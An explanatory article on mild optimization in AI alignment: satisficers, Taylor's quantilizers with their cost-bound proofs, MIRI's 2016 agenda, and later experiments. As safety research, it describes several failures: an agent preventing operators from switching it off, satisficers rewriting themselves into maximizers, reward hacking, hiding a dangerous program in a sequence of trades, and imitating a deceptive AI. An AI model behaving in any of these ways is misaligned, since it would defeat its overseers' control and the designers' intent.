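# Mild optimization: building capable agents that do not optimize too hard

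## The problem, and why asking for "good enough" does not solve it (1956 to 2016)

Mild optimization is the problem of designing an artificial agent that pursues a goal well enough for the task at hand and then stops looking for better solutions. Some writers call it soft or limited optimization. The usual example comes from *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia where researchers wrote about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. In the example, someone asks a highly capable AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car and stops, while an agent without that restraint keeps trying to raise its car-painting score, even at the twentieth decimal place, and may end up filling galaxies with pink cars.

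The entry has no byline or date of composition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), probably wrote it, since an index of the Arbital archive credits him with a companion entry that uses the same pink cars. The LessWrong collection *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates Arbital's alignment writing to roughly 2015 to 2017, and *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* puts the end of the project in 2017. The entry was probably not written before September 2015, because it discusses a proposal that Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, posted that month. The 2025 date on *Mild optimization*, LessWrong's copy of the entry, is the date of a later edit.

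### Why a modest goal still drives extreme effort

The argument starts from the standard model of rational choice. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action is to lead to each outcome. A maximizer is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility.

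Designers who build a maximizer have to write down its utility function, and they will get it partly wrong. The true utility is what the designers want but cannot write down in full, and the proxy utility is the score they actually give the agent. The two may agree on ordinary actions but differ on extreme ones. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure.

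In 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described one way this happens. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values, because it gives up nothing by doing so. If people care about one of those other variables, the result can be very bad. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's July 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, quotes Russell's passage.

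Suppose a robot has ten hours to divide between painting, which its proxy counts, and keeping paint off the neighbours' property, which the proxy ignores. The proxy is *x*, the hours spent painting, and the true utility is √*x* + √(10 − *x*). True utility is 3.16 with no painting and rises with the proxy to a peak of 4.47 at five hours, so the proxy is a good guide up to that point. True utility then falls to 4.24 at eight hours and to 3.16 at ten, where the proxy is highest, so maximizing the proxy is no better than not painting at all. An agent that stopped somewhere in the middle would have done well with the same faulty proxy.

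Giving the agent a goal that it can finish does not avoid this. Suppose the utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. A plan that succeeds with probability *p* then has expected utility 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*, so the agent ranks plans only by their chance of success. In Arbital's example, it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car to one with a 0.999 chance, even if the first plan takes far more effort and resources, because the utility function includes neither.

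The agent then has a reason to paint extra cars as insurance. Suppose each car it paints has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of not counting, perhaps because the paint fails or a sensor misreads the colour. One car gives an expected utility of 0.999, two give 0.999999, and *n* cars give 1 − 0.001ⁿ. The gains shrink very fast but never reach zero, and a maximizer takes any gain, however small. Arbital gives a general sufficient condition: if for every prospect the agent could secure there is a slightly better one that takes one more erg of energy (a tiny unit), the agent will use all the energy it can reach. Whether this condition holds depends on the world as well as the agent. If at some point more energy added no more certainty, the agent would have no reason to go on. But an agent that can never be fully sure of its sensor readings or of what will happen tomorrow can usually find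 a way to become a little surer.

Some of those ways involve people. In a 2016 talk, reproduced in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor described a robot whose goal is to have a sandwich in the room. Walking over and making one has a 99.9% chance of success. Part of the remaining risk is that a human might switch the robot off halfway, and a policy that prevents such interruptions might raise the figure to 99.9999%. The goal is harmless and correctly specified, yet a robot that maximizes its chance of success has a reason to stop its operators from switching it off.

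### Satisficing

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent what counts as good enough. The idea goes back to 1956, when the economist Herbert Simon argued that living creatures, with their limited knowledge and ability to calculate, "satisfice", meaning they take an option that meets their needs rather than look for the best one available. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested designing AI agents the same way. Such a satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility passes a set threshold.

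If the designers only cap the utility, as in the 0-or-1 function for the pink car, the agent is still a maximizer, with all the trouble just described. The threshold has to apply to *expected* utility, so that the agent accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of a pink car. This is an improvement, since the agent may now take the ordinary plan of fetching a brush. But the rule also permits extreme plans that raise the chance to 0.99999999, because they meet the threshold too.

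Which plan the agent carries out then depends on the order in which it considers them, which the threshold does not specify. Taylor and colleagues describe a clever system instructed to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips, with a satisficing threshold of 99.9%. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. That strategy may well meet the threshold, and the search would then end. Satisficing would work if easy strategies always came up before extreme ones, but a simple strategy like "make as many as you can" may be easier to find than a careful production plan that stops near the right number. Taylor and colleagues note that Bostrom acknowledged the flaw.

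### How a satisficer can become a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, had already raised a worse possibility. Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, considered a satisficer able to rewrite its own program. Let U be its utility function. In general,

E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U),

because the maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes takes another. Now suppose the satisficer has found some strategy S that meets its threshold. Turning itself into a maximizer, which could then carry out S or something better, meets the threshold too. If S is complicated and self-modification is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to pass. Armstrong allowed one exception, where other agents penalize maximizers for being maximizers.

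By itself, this shows only that a satisficer *may* turn itself into a maximizer. Several readers asked why an agent that already meets its threshold would bother, and one, BruceyB, answered with a case where it must do so to meet its target. Sally is a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips in expectation. A game show opens with a coin toss. If Sally loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, since 9 meets her target, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which falls short. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets the target.

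The case depends on Sally deciding one move at a time. A satisficer that chose a complete strategy in advance would commit to refusing the first offer without changing its own program. This is only limited help, because in this game that is also the maximizer's strategy. The satisficer would still differ from a maximizer where several strategies pass the threshold, since it could choose among them by whatever rule it started with.

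Other readers objected to Armstrong's definition. One pointed out that under it, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips should accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is 10, even though the agent will almost certainly end up with nothing. It seems more natural to cap the value of each outcome at 9 before averaging. The gamble is then worth almost nothing, and the agent just makes its 9 paperclips. Armstrong replied to proposals of this kind that they describe a maximizer with a bounded utility function. That seems right, and it means the capped agent has the same problem as the one in the pink car example, because it still works without limit to raise the *probability* of reaching the cap. So the word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for the general case, but neither reading of "good enough" gives a reliably mild agent.

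Arbital distinguishes two properties. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of deciding, and so would accept a successor that decides the same way. It is reflectively stable if it would keep its present way of deciding when it could change itself or build other agents. A satisficer is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because it would accept either a satisficing successor or a maximizing one. Armstrong's inequality also implies that a maximizer would refuse the reverse change, because it expects to lose utility by becoming a satisficer whenever the two would act differently.

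The change can happen without an AI rewriting its own code. In the course of ordinary work, an agent sets up many devices and subroutines that, like a thermostat, force one part of the world toward a particular state. At many steps in its reasoning, taking the top-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one, and a satisficer has no reason to avoid the top-ranked option. Arbital's entry concludes that a mild-looking satisficer gives no guarantee that the whole process stays mild unless all the agent's thinking runs on fixed algorithms that never maximize, and the agent sets up nothing in its surroundings more complicated than a pocket calculator.

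A simple limit on effort fails for the same reason. A sufficiently clever but lazy person might build an AI to do the work, because that takes less effort overall. An agent with a limit on its own effort could likewise stay within it by building a second machine that optimizes without one. A satisfactory definition of mildness would have to count the optimizing done by anything the agent builds, including optimizers it creates by accident. Building another agent with the same limit could still qualify as mild.

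### Mildness, low impact and limited tasks

Mild optimization is easy to confuse with limited tasks and low impact. A limited task is a goal of bounded scope, such as making one car pink. Designers penalize a low-impact agent for side effects so that it achieves its goal while changing little else. In *New paper*, the July 2016 announcement of its agenda, MIRI explained that an impact measure limits how much change a system decides to cause, while mild optimization limits the resources that go into the decision.

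None of these properties is enough alone. The pink-car maximizer has a limited task but still goes to tremendous lengths to be certain of completing it. An agent that is only mild might, with little effort, find a plan that turns the galaxies pink.

Asking for low impact also fails, though less obviously. An agent that minimizes its side effects is still optimizing, and it will push its impact score as close to zero as it can, even by strange means. Taylor and colleagues describe a system whose operator wants a house built with little impact. Living in the house would affect the operator's life, career and local economy for years, and an impact measure may count all of those effects. The system can therefore improve its score by building the house and keeping the operator out.

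The case on Arbital for using all three together is that each covers for flaws in the others. A mild agent gets the impact "pretty low" and leaves it there, which puts less strain on an impact measure with a subtle mistake in it. MIRI gave mildness the same supporting role when it first announced the research program in May 2016. It said that if the low-impact criteria turned out to be missing something, designers would like a way to tell the system "don't try too hard", since large impacts tend to come from large efforts, though it conceded that the correspondence is imperfect. Arbital also cautions, drawing on security engineering, that designers should still try to make every component sound by itself and treat mildness as a fallback in case they have failed.

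### The 2016 research agenda

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, listed mild optimization as the seventh of eight research problems, to which MIRI planned to devote about half of its research time. The problem was how to design AI systems and objective functions that don't optimize more than they have to. Such a system would put in enough effort to achieve its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible. Taylor and her coauthors observed that many AI systems of the time were already mild because they lacked the resources and ability to optimize harder. That protection would weaken as the technology improved.

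They found partial precedents in existing practice. Regularization techniques penalize a model during training for fitting its data too closely, and researchers had used them to learn less extreme policies that carried over better to new situations. Early stopping ends training before the fit is perfect, for much the same purpose. Both address a small version of Goodhart's law, where accuracy on the training data is the proxy and accuracy on new data is the goal. Computer game makers limit how many moves ahead a chess program searches, because a program at full strength is no fun to play against and the real goal of challenging the player without crushing them is hard to write down as a score.

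The game designer can limit optimization with a single setting, search depth, which the program cannot increase. Designers of general agents lack this advantage. Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear how to regularize AI systems in general against optimizing too hard, because it was not clear how to measure optimization. Some metrics came close. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence" scores an agent by its performance across many environments, and "empowerment" measures an agent's influence over what it will later observe. But these metrics measure capability, and a very capable agent can exert little effort on a given job. Taylor and colleagues knew of no attempt to use any such metric to restrain a system.

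They proposed several lines of work. One was to penalize displays of high intelligence. The penalty was meant to make a system finish quickly and waste little, but it could easily just make the system stupider. Another was to build test environments modelled on classic Atari games, with deliberate glitches that a clever enough sequence of moves could exploit. A good method would earn a high score without using the glitches, and so avoid reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. They also wanted to extend Taylor's quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from among the better actions, which they thought was a promising direction. Finally, they expected progress on the eighth problem on their list, removing an agent's incentives to gain resources or modify itself, to help. If an agent did not tend to acquire more computing power, its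 designers could increase its abilities gradually until the results were good enough, much as the chess programmer does.

The glitchy games would have tested only part of the problem, because an agent in an Atari game can exploit a bug but can't build a second agent outside the game. Arbital's entry calls reflective stability the key subproblem and describes it as hard to demonstrate in the machine learning of the day or in any toy setting, so the main way to make progress was to analyze idealized agents mathematically.

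Little came of the agenda as a program. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) put most of the agenda's research under two headings, error tolerance and value specification. On a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), MIRI had predicted a 3 for each in 2016 but gave them a 1 and a 2. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) still called the problems highly important, but described the work as "less obviously tractable" than MIRI's other research and said the people working on it had moved to other projects.

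Taylor, who had led the work, gave a more personal explanation in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS stands for the agenda's title). The group had chosen problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong intuition that progress was possible. The concrete ideas Taylor reports were about a different problem on the list, how a classifier can recognize ambiguous cases, and even those looked in retrospect like a dead end. Taylor had also spent most of the period on other questions. Taylor thought the problems were hard to solve with theory alone because there was no clear mathematical standard for a solution. Mild optimization lacked such a standard because, without a measure of optimization, nobody could state the theorem that a mild agent should satisfy.

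## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better actions (2015 to 2016)

In September 2015, before the agenda came out, Taylor had proposed a kind of limited agent about which something can be proved. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which assigns probabilities to actions in a way its designers trust, such as how likely a person would be to take each action in the same position. It then picks at random from the better actions. "Optimizing too hard" can then be measured by how much more likely the agent makes an action than the base distribution does. The full paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, appeared in 2016 in the collected papers of the *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop, run by AAAI, an association of AI researchers.

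MIRI described the agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The utility function directs it toward good outcomes by routes a person might not have thought of, and the base distribution keeps it near ordinary behaviour. If the designers ask for lower cancer rates, a maximizer with a carelessly written utility function might lower them by spreading some other fatal illness. A quantilizer is much less likely to do this, because people hardly ever choose such a plan. MIRI hoped that, for the same reason, a quantilizer would also be unlikely to hand its decisions over to a maximizer, the step that can make a satisficer unsafe.

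### The definition

Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the base distribution gives to action *a*. A *q*-quantilizer ranks all actions by expected proxy utility and goes down the list from the top, adding up their base probabilities until the total reaches *q*. It discards everything below that point and samples from the rest. Each action it keeps in full has probability

*Q*(*a*) = *p*(*a*)/*q*.

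If the cut-off falls partway through an action, that action gets whatever probability is left. Here is a 20% quantilizer choosing among four ways to paint a car pink:

| Method | Proxy score | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a specialist | 9 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Spray it at home | 7 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Use a roller | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Use a brush | 3 | 0.60 | 0 |

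The first two methods make up 0.15 of the base distribution, so the top 20% also includes 0.05 from the roller's share. Dividing each method's part of the top 20% by 0.2 gives the last column.

With *q* = 1, the agent simply copies the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, the agent becomes a maximizer and takes only the top-ranked action. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that it can still choose only among actions to which the base distribution gives some probability.

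### The cost bound

Let *c*(*a*) be the harm from action *a* that the proxy misses. Taylor suggested measuring it as the amount by which *a* is worse than doing nothing, according to the true utility, or zero if *a* is no worse. The agent does not need to know *c*. The proof only requires that *c* is never negative.

No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. Actions kept in full have probability exactly *p*(*a*)/*q*, discarded ones have zero, and the one at the cut-off gets at most its full share. So *Q*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q* for every action. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

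Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. A 10% quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times the base distribution's, and a 1% quantilizer's is at most 100 times. If *c* is 1 for catastrophic actions and 0 for the rest, the expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe, so the bound limits that probability too. If a person would cause a catastrophe one time in a million, a 1% quantilizer would do so at most one time in ten thousand.

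Taylor had published an early form of this result in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a post about a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom after studying ordinary ones. The post compares the machine's distribution over burritos with the natural one and finds the burrito whose probability has risen by the largest factor. The base-2 logarithm of that factor is the machine's "bits of unnaturalness", and each extra bit doubles the bound on cost. A 50% quantilizer adds at most one bit, and a 1% quantilizer adds at most about 6.6. KL divergence, a more common measure of how far one distribution is from another, averages the logarithms of these ratios instead of taking the largest. One commenter thought the largest ratio would be harder for a system to game.

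### Why no other strategy does better

Taylor also proved that, among all strategies that meet this bound for every possible cost function, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility.

The first step is to show that the bound limits the probability of each action. Suppose a strategy *P* gives some action *a*\* a probability above *p*(*a*\*)/*q*. Take the cost function that assigns 1/*p*(*a*\*) to *a*\* and zero to every other action. The base distribution's expected cost is then *p*(*a*\*) × 1/*p*(*a*\*) = 1, while the expected cost of *P* is *P*(*a*\*)/*p*(*a*\*), which is more than 1/*q*. So *P* breaks the bound. (If the base distribution never takes *a*\*, any positive cost on it breaks the bound.) A strategy that meets the bound for every cost function must therefore give each action *a* a probability of at most *p*(*a*)/*q*.

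Given those caps, maximizing utility means giving the top-ranked action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is exactly what a quantilizer does. Any other strategy gives probability to a worse action while a better one is still below its cap, so moving some of that probability to the better action would increase utility.

The cap used in the proof is also why the agent has to choose at random. An agent that always takes the same action gives it probability 1, which the cap allows only if the base distribution takes that action at least a fraction *q* of the time. Carey notes that it does not help to pick the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy utility and resemblance to human behaviour. When there are very many possible actions, each is very rare under the base distribution, so the hidden cost of the chosen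 one can be arbitrarily large.

### A worked example

Suppose the base distribution gives equal probability to 1,000 plans, with proxy scores from 1 to 1,000. The top-scoring plan has a hidden harm of 10,000 and the others have none. True utility is the score minus the harm, and doing nothing has a true utility of 0.

| Strategy | Plans it may choose | Average proxy score | Expected cost | Expected true utility |
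|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1,000 | 500.5 | 10 | 490.5 |
| 10% quantilizer | 100 | 950.5 | 100 | 850.5 |
| 1% quantilizer | 10 | 995.5 | 1,000 | −4.5 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | −9,000 |

Both quantilizers have the highest expected cost that the bound allows, because the costly plan ranks at the very top. The 10% quantilizer does much better than the base distribution. The 1% quantilizer avoids the costly plan nine times out of ten but still does slightly worse on average than doing nothing. Its proxy score is only 45 points higher than the 10% quantilizer's, while its expected cost is 900 higher.

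Designers usually don't know which plan causes the large loss. If they knew it was the top plan, as in this example, they could avoid the loss completely by dropping that plan or always taking the tenth-best. But if the tenth-best plan caused the loss, an agent that always took it would lose 10,000 every time. Designers who knew something about where the proxy fails could do better than a quantilizer, and if they knew that it fails mostly at the extreme top, cutting off the top could be the right choice.

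### The adversarial reading

In January 2016 Taylor gave a second justification, which starts from Goodhart's law. Suppose designers know that, over the base distribution, the expected size of the gap between their proxy and true utility is at most *k*. This bound allows large errors on rare actions. If *k* is 1 and the base distribution gives some action a probability of one in a million, the proxy could overrate that action by a million without violating the bound, and a maximizer may well pick it.

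Taylor turned this into a game. The agent decides whether to act at all and, if so, with what probabilities. An adversary then chooses the true utility, within the limit *k*, to make the result as bad as possible. Making an action better than its proxy score would use up some of the limit and help the agent, so the adversary only ever makes actions worse. The gap is therefore a non-negative cost, as in the first proof. The adversary does the most damage by putting all of it on an action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. Against a *q*-quantilizer that takes away *k*/*q*, so the agent is sure of at least

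(expected proxy utility) − *k*/*q*.

If the agent acts, its best strategy is a quantilizer for some value of *q*. It should act only if the guaranteed amount is above zero, which is the value of doing nothing.

Designers can also use the formula to set *q*. For the 1,000 plans above, with an average error of 10, the best choice is to keep about the top 14%, which guarantees about 859. If the average error is 100, the best fraction rises to about 45% and the guarantee falls to about 553. At an average error of 500, the agent should copy the base distribution, and above 500.5 it should decline to act. The agent should therefore optimize the proxy less when the designers trust it less. In practice, they would have to estimate *k* by judging the true utility of a good sample of ordinary actions.

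Searching for high proxy scores tends to find actions that the proxy overrates, so a strong search can have much the same effect as an adversary choosing the true utility to hurt the agent. This is a reason to assume an adversary even though none exists. How close the effect comes to the worst case depends on the proxy, and for many tasks the bound is probably much too cautious.

### Repeated decisions

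The bound covers a single decision, and it gets much weaker when an agent quantilizes many decisions one at a time. In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that much utility, and the base distribution is uniform. An agent that 12.5%-quantilizes each game separately picks both numbers between 0.875 and 1, so its choices fall in a square that covers 1/64 of all possible pairs. If the whole hidden cost lies in that square, the agent's expected cost is 64 times that of the base distribution.

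The agent could instead treat the pair of numbers as one action. The best 12.5% of pairs are those that add up to at least 1.5, and sampling from them multiplies the expected cost by at most 8. This is safer but gives a lower average total of about 1.67, compared with 1.875 for separate quantilizing and 1 for the base distribution.

An agent that quantilizes *n* decisions separately can cause up to (1/*q*)ⁿ times the expected harm of the base distribution. To keep that factor to 100 over a hundred decisions, it could discard only the worst 4.5% of actions each time, which is barely different from copying the base distribution. Ranking whole sequences of actions would keep the original bound, but the agent would need to plan everything in advance.

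Quantilizing each step separately is fine if the cost of a sequence is just the sum of the costs of its steps, because each step's expected cost, and so the total, rises by a factor of at most 1/*q*. Taylor warned that this assumption can fail badly. For example, an AI might buy or sell one share of Google every minute, with a base distribution that gives each option equal probability. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million minutes, runs the resulting file as a program. The AI could time its trades to spell out the code of a dangerous AI. No single trade is more than twice as likely as before, so under an additive cost function the expected cost at most doubles, even though the base distribution would almost never have produced that sequence.

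The example shows only that the additive assumption would permit this outcome. Taylor did not think quantilizing each trade separately would lead to it. Taylor left open whether a weaker assumption would allow separate quantilizing and still rule out the hidden program.

The burrito machine has a related problem. One burrito from a slightly unnatural distribution is probably safe, but someone with a great many burritos could infer most of the distribution, which might contain a dangerous message. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* suggests also limiting how unnatural the process that chooses the distribution can be.

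### Butterfly effects

The bound says that cost rises by at most a factor of 1/*q*, which gives little protection if ordinary actions already have very large costs. They might, because even making one burrito could change the course of history, for better or worse, through a long chain of small consequences. The good and bad possibilities roughly cancel out for a person, who cannot tell which will happen, but a very capable agent might be able to tell.

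Suppose half of all ordinary actions are worth +100 and the other half −100. The base distribution's expected value is 0 and its expected cost is 50. If the proxy happens to rank the bad half higher, a 50% quantilizer, which has only one bit of unnaturalness, takes only bad actions. Its expected cost is 100, which is within the bound of twice the base cost, but its expected value falls from 0 to −100.

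A commenter on *Learning a concept using only positive examples* argued that the theorem limits a quantilizer's losses but not how far its overall utility can fall below that of an agent acting at random. This seems correct, because the bound covers only harms. The bound is most useful for tasks where the worst ordinary action does limited damage and there are no large hidden benefits to lose.

Taylor suggested limiting how far an agent's computations can exploit butterfly effects, though there was no worked-out method for doing this. Another commenter proposed detecting the problem by having the agent predict the future with and without a given burrito. If the two predictions differ greatly for many burritos, the agent can foresee butterfly effects, but if they do so for only a few, it should avoid those burritos.

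### Finding a base distribution

Taylor and colleagues thought the main difficulty with quantilizers was choosing the base distribution. An action drawn at random from it has to be safe, and one drawn at random from, say, its top 1% has to be likely to accomplish the task.

These two requirements are in tension. Suppose a draw from the base distribution solves the task with probability *s* and causes a catastrophe with probability *r*. To succeed reliably, the agent has to discard nearly all the failures, so *q* cannot be much larger than *s*. The bound on the chance of catastrophe, *r*/*q*, is then about *r*/*s*. This ratio is small for painting a car, since most plans work and almost none are catastrophic. But suppose one human plan in a billion would cure cancer and one in ten billion would cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe could then be as high as one in ten, even though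 a person choosing among those plans would almost never cause one.

Designers can sometimes make success more likely by changing the situation. If they want a paperclip, they can leave steel, a way to melt it and some manipulator arms within the agent's reach, so that many of the plans that work are safe.

The usual suggestion is to base the distribution on human behaviour, but one reader pointed out that a very good model of a person may predict almost with certainty what that person will do, which leaves the quantilizer nothing to choose from. With a worse model, the spread in the predictions comes from the model's errors, so it is a poor guide to what the person might do. People could add variety by deliberately acting at random, but it isn't clear how they would do so usefully. The same reader suggested basing each action's probability on its impact, which would require a reliable way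 to measure impact.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a later post, considers a model trained on human writing. Designers would ask it how a good person would carry out the task, draw about 1/*q* answers and keep the best (best-of-N sampling). Even a single answer may imitate someone who only believes they are good. Asking for an "extremely capable" person makes the answers more useful and less ordinary. With many draws, the best answer may come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that is posing as a brilliant biologist. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model by about as much as it is more powerful.

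One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of agent on tasks that need only light filtering of a distribution that really is safe, and were never meant to make such models safer. The commenter was more worried that the training data would be unsafe to begin with. On this view, the cost bound is sound but offers little protection until someone finds a safe starting point, which is the harder problem.

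### Can anyone compute it?

When Taylor proposed quantilizers, a reader objected that no practical algorithm seemed to exist for them when *q* is very small. Sampling from the top millionth of a distribution takes about a million draws, and in such cases designers would want the agent to search for a good action directly. It was also unclear how to train an agent to perform well against every possible cost function, since nobody can write down the true one.

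As a remedy, the reader proposed protecting only against cost functions that a machine can compute efficiently and learn. Designers could then train two systems together, one that chooses actions and one that looks for a cost function under which those actions do badly.

Taylor replied that drawing many samples works if *q* is not too low, and suggested a betting game for other cases. The agent acts, and a second system bets on whether a given action came from the agent or from the base distribution. Suppose a bet on the agent wins 1 if the action came from the agent and loses 1/*q* if it came from the base distribution. If the second system makes this bet whenever it sees action *a*, its expected gain is proportional to *P*(*a*) − *p*(*a*)/*q*. It can profit only if the agent exceeds the cap of *p*(*a*)/*q* for some action, so training the agent to prevent such profits enforces the quantilizer's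 condition without anyone having to learn the cost function.

The reader answered that this was the same idea, because a trained bettor can only detect patterns it can learn. The agent becomes practical to train, but the guarantee no longer covers every cost function. An action that is harmful in a way the bettor cannot recognize could become far more than 1/*q* times as likely.

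## Tests, extensions and objections (2017 to 2024)

The cost bound on quantilizers covers only the harms that a proxy misses, but a proxy can miss benefits too. In 2019 Carey worked out which guarantees still hold when it does, then trained quantilizers on three simulated tasks to see how they behave.

### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

Carey splits the true utility into an explicit reward *U*, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward *I*, which nobody has written down. The agent also has human demonstrations of the task, which supply the base distribution. The only requirement is that *I* averages at least −*k* over the demonstrations, so a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions has to show it in the demonstrations. The agent looks for the strategy with the highest guaranteed total of *U* and *I* for any *I* that meets this requirement.

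Which strategy wins depends on how far *I* can go in each direction.

| Limit on the implicit reward | Best strategy | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never above *c* | Quantilizer | Its average proxy score − *k*/*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
| Never below −*c* | Maximizer or imitator, whichever guarantees more | Highest proxy score − *c*, or the demonstrations' average − *k* |
| None | Imitator | The demonstrations' average − *k* |

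With *c* = 0, the first row is Taylor's original guarantee, which was 850.5 for a 10% quantilizer (*k* = 10) in the earlier example of 1,000 plans. If plans can also have hidden benefits of up to 5, the guarantee drops by another 45, because hidden benefits in ordinary plans can mask larger hidden harms in the average, and the quantilizer may keep the harmful plans and discard the beneficial ones.

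Suppose that hidden damage from any plan is at most 50, while hidden benefits have no limit. A maximizer is guaranteed at least 1,000 − 50 = 950. The 10% quantilizer is guaranteed 950.5 − 50 = 900.5, since all of its plans might carry the full damage, and an imitator is guaranteed 490.5. If the damage can reach 10,000, the maximizer's guarantee falls to −9,000 and imitation is best. The quantilizer doesn't have the best guarantee in either case.

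If hidden penalties and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, any departure from imitation can be ruinous. A strategy that differs from the demonstrations must take some action more often than people do and another less often. Suppose the more frequent action has a huge hidden penalty and the less frequent one a huge hidden benefit, sized so that they cancel out in the demonstrations. They no longer cancel out for the agent, so its loss can be arbitrarily large. An open-ended agent whose actions have large butterfly effects, good and bad, is closest to this case.

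### Three simulated tasks

Carey adapted three standard test environments by giving the agent a faulty reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | True score | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | One point lost per time step | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time upright plus distance | Leaned forward and fell over |
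| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Game score, less a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey played all the Mountain Car games. Carey and a student volunteer made the Hopper demonstrations (their reported counts add up to 3,735, not 3,835), and the pinball games came from a public collection. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction *q* and trained a neural network to imitate those. The imitator learned from all the demonstrations, and the maximizer learned by trial and error to raise the proxy score.

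The quantilizers beat the maximizers on true score in all three tasks, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, at *q* = 0.01. Larger values of *q* made little difference in Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks. Carey's abstract says that quantilization outperformed the baselines, which overstates the result because imitation was one of them.

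The paper is also inconsistent about *q*. The methods description gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5, but the plots show results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The only setting that clearly beat imitation was well outside the stated range.

The theory did not predict this pattern. Quantilizing should have worked best in pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the implicit reward has an upper limit. Carey points out that, unlike in the theory, the agents had only a sample of the base distribution and the networks only approximated the behaviour they were copying. Sample size probably mattered too, since the top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only about four in pinball. Hopper also had a helpful proxy. Among the human players, more forward lean went with better performance, so selecting for lean picked out the better games. The proxy failed only when the maximizer pushed lean beyond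 anything people did.

### Many-step decisions

Quantilizing each step of a long task separately lets the possible harm multiply. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) instead had the agent choose at random where to end up. Their agent learns from the reward it observes in each state, which is wrong in a few corrupt states. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the top score.

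Without assumptions about corruption, every agent can fail badly, because the rewards for showering might be accurate and those for baking cakes false. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most a fraction *ε* of states are corrupt and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that good states are common, meaning that on a scale from 0 to 1, at most a fraction *δ* of states have a true reward below *δ*. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least *δ*, and stays in it.

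At least a fraction 1 − *δ* of all states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most *ε*/(1 − *δ*). The average true reward is then at least

*δ* × (1 − *ε*/(1 − *δ*)).

The best choice is *δ* = 1 − √*ε*, which guarantees a true reward of at least (1 − √*ε*)², or about 0.94 if 0.1% of states are corrupt. Under the same assumptions, a reward maximizer can get almost no true reward, and so can an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one.

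The agent has to randomize over states rather than actions. Suppose 99 of 100 available actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to an honest state with a slightly lower reward. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will almost always end up in the corrupt state. An agent that picks at random between the two states will end up in the honest state half the time.

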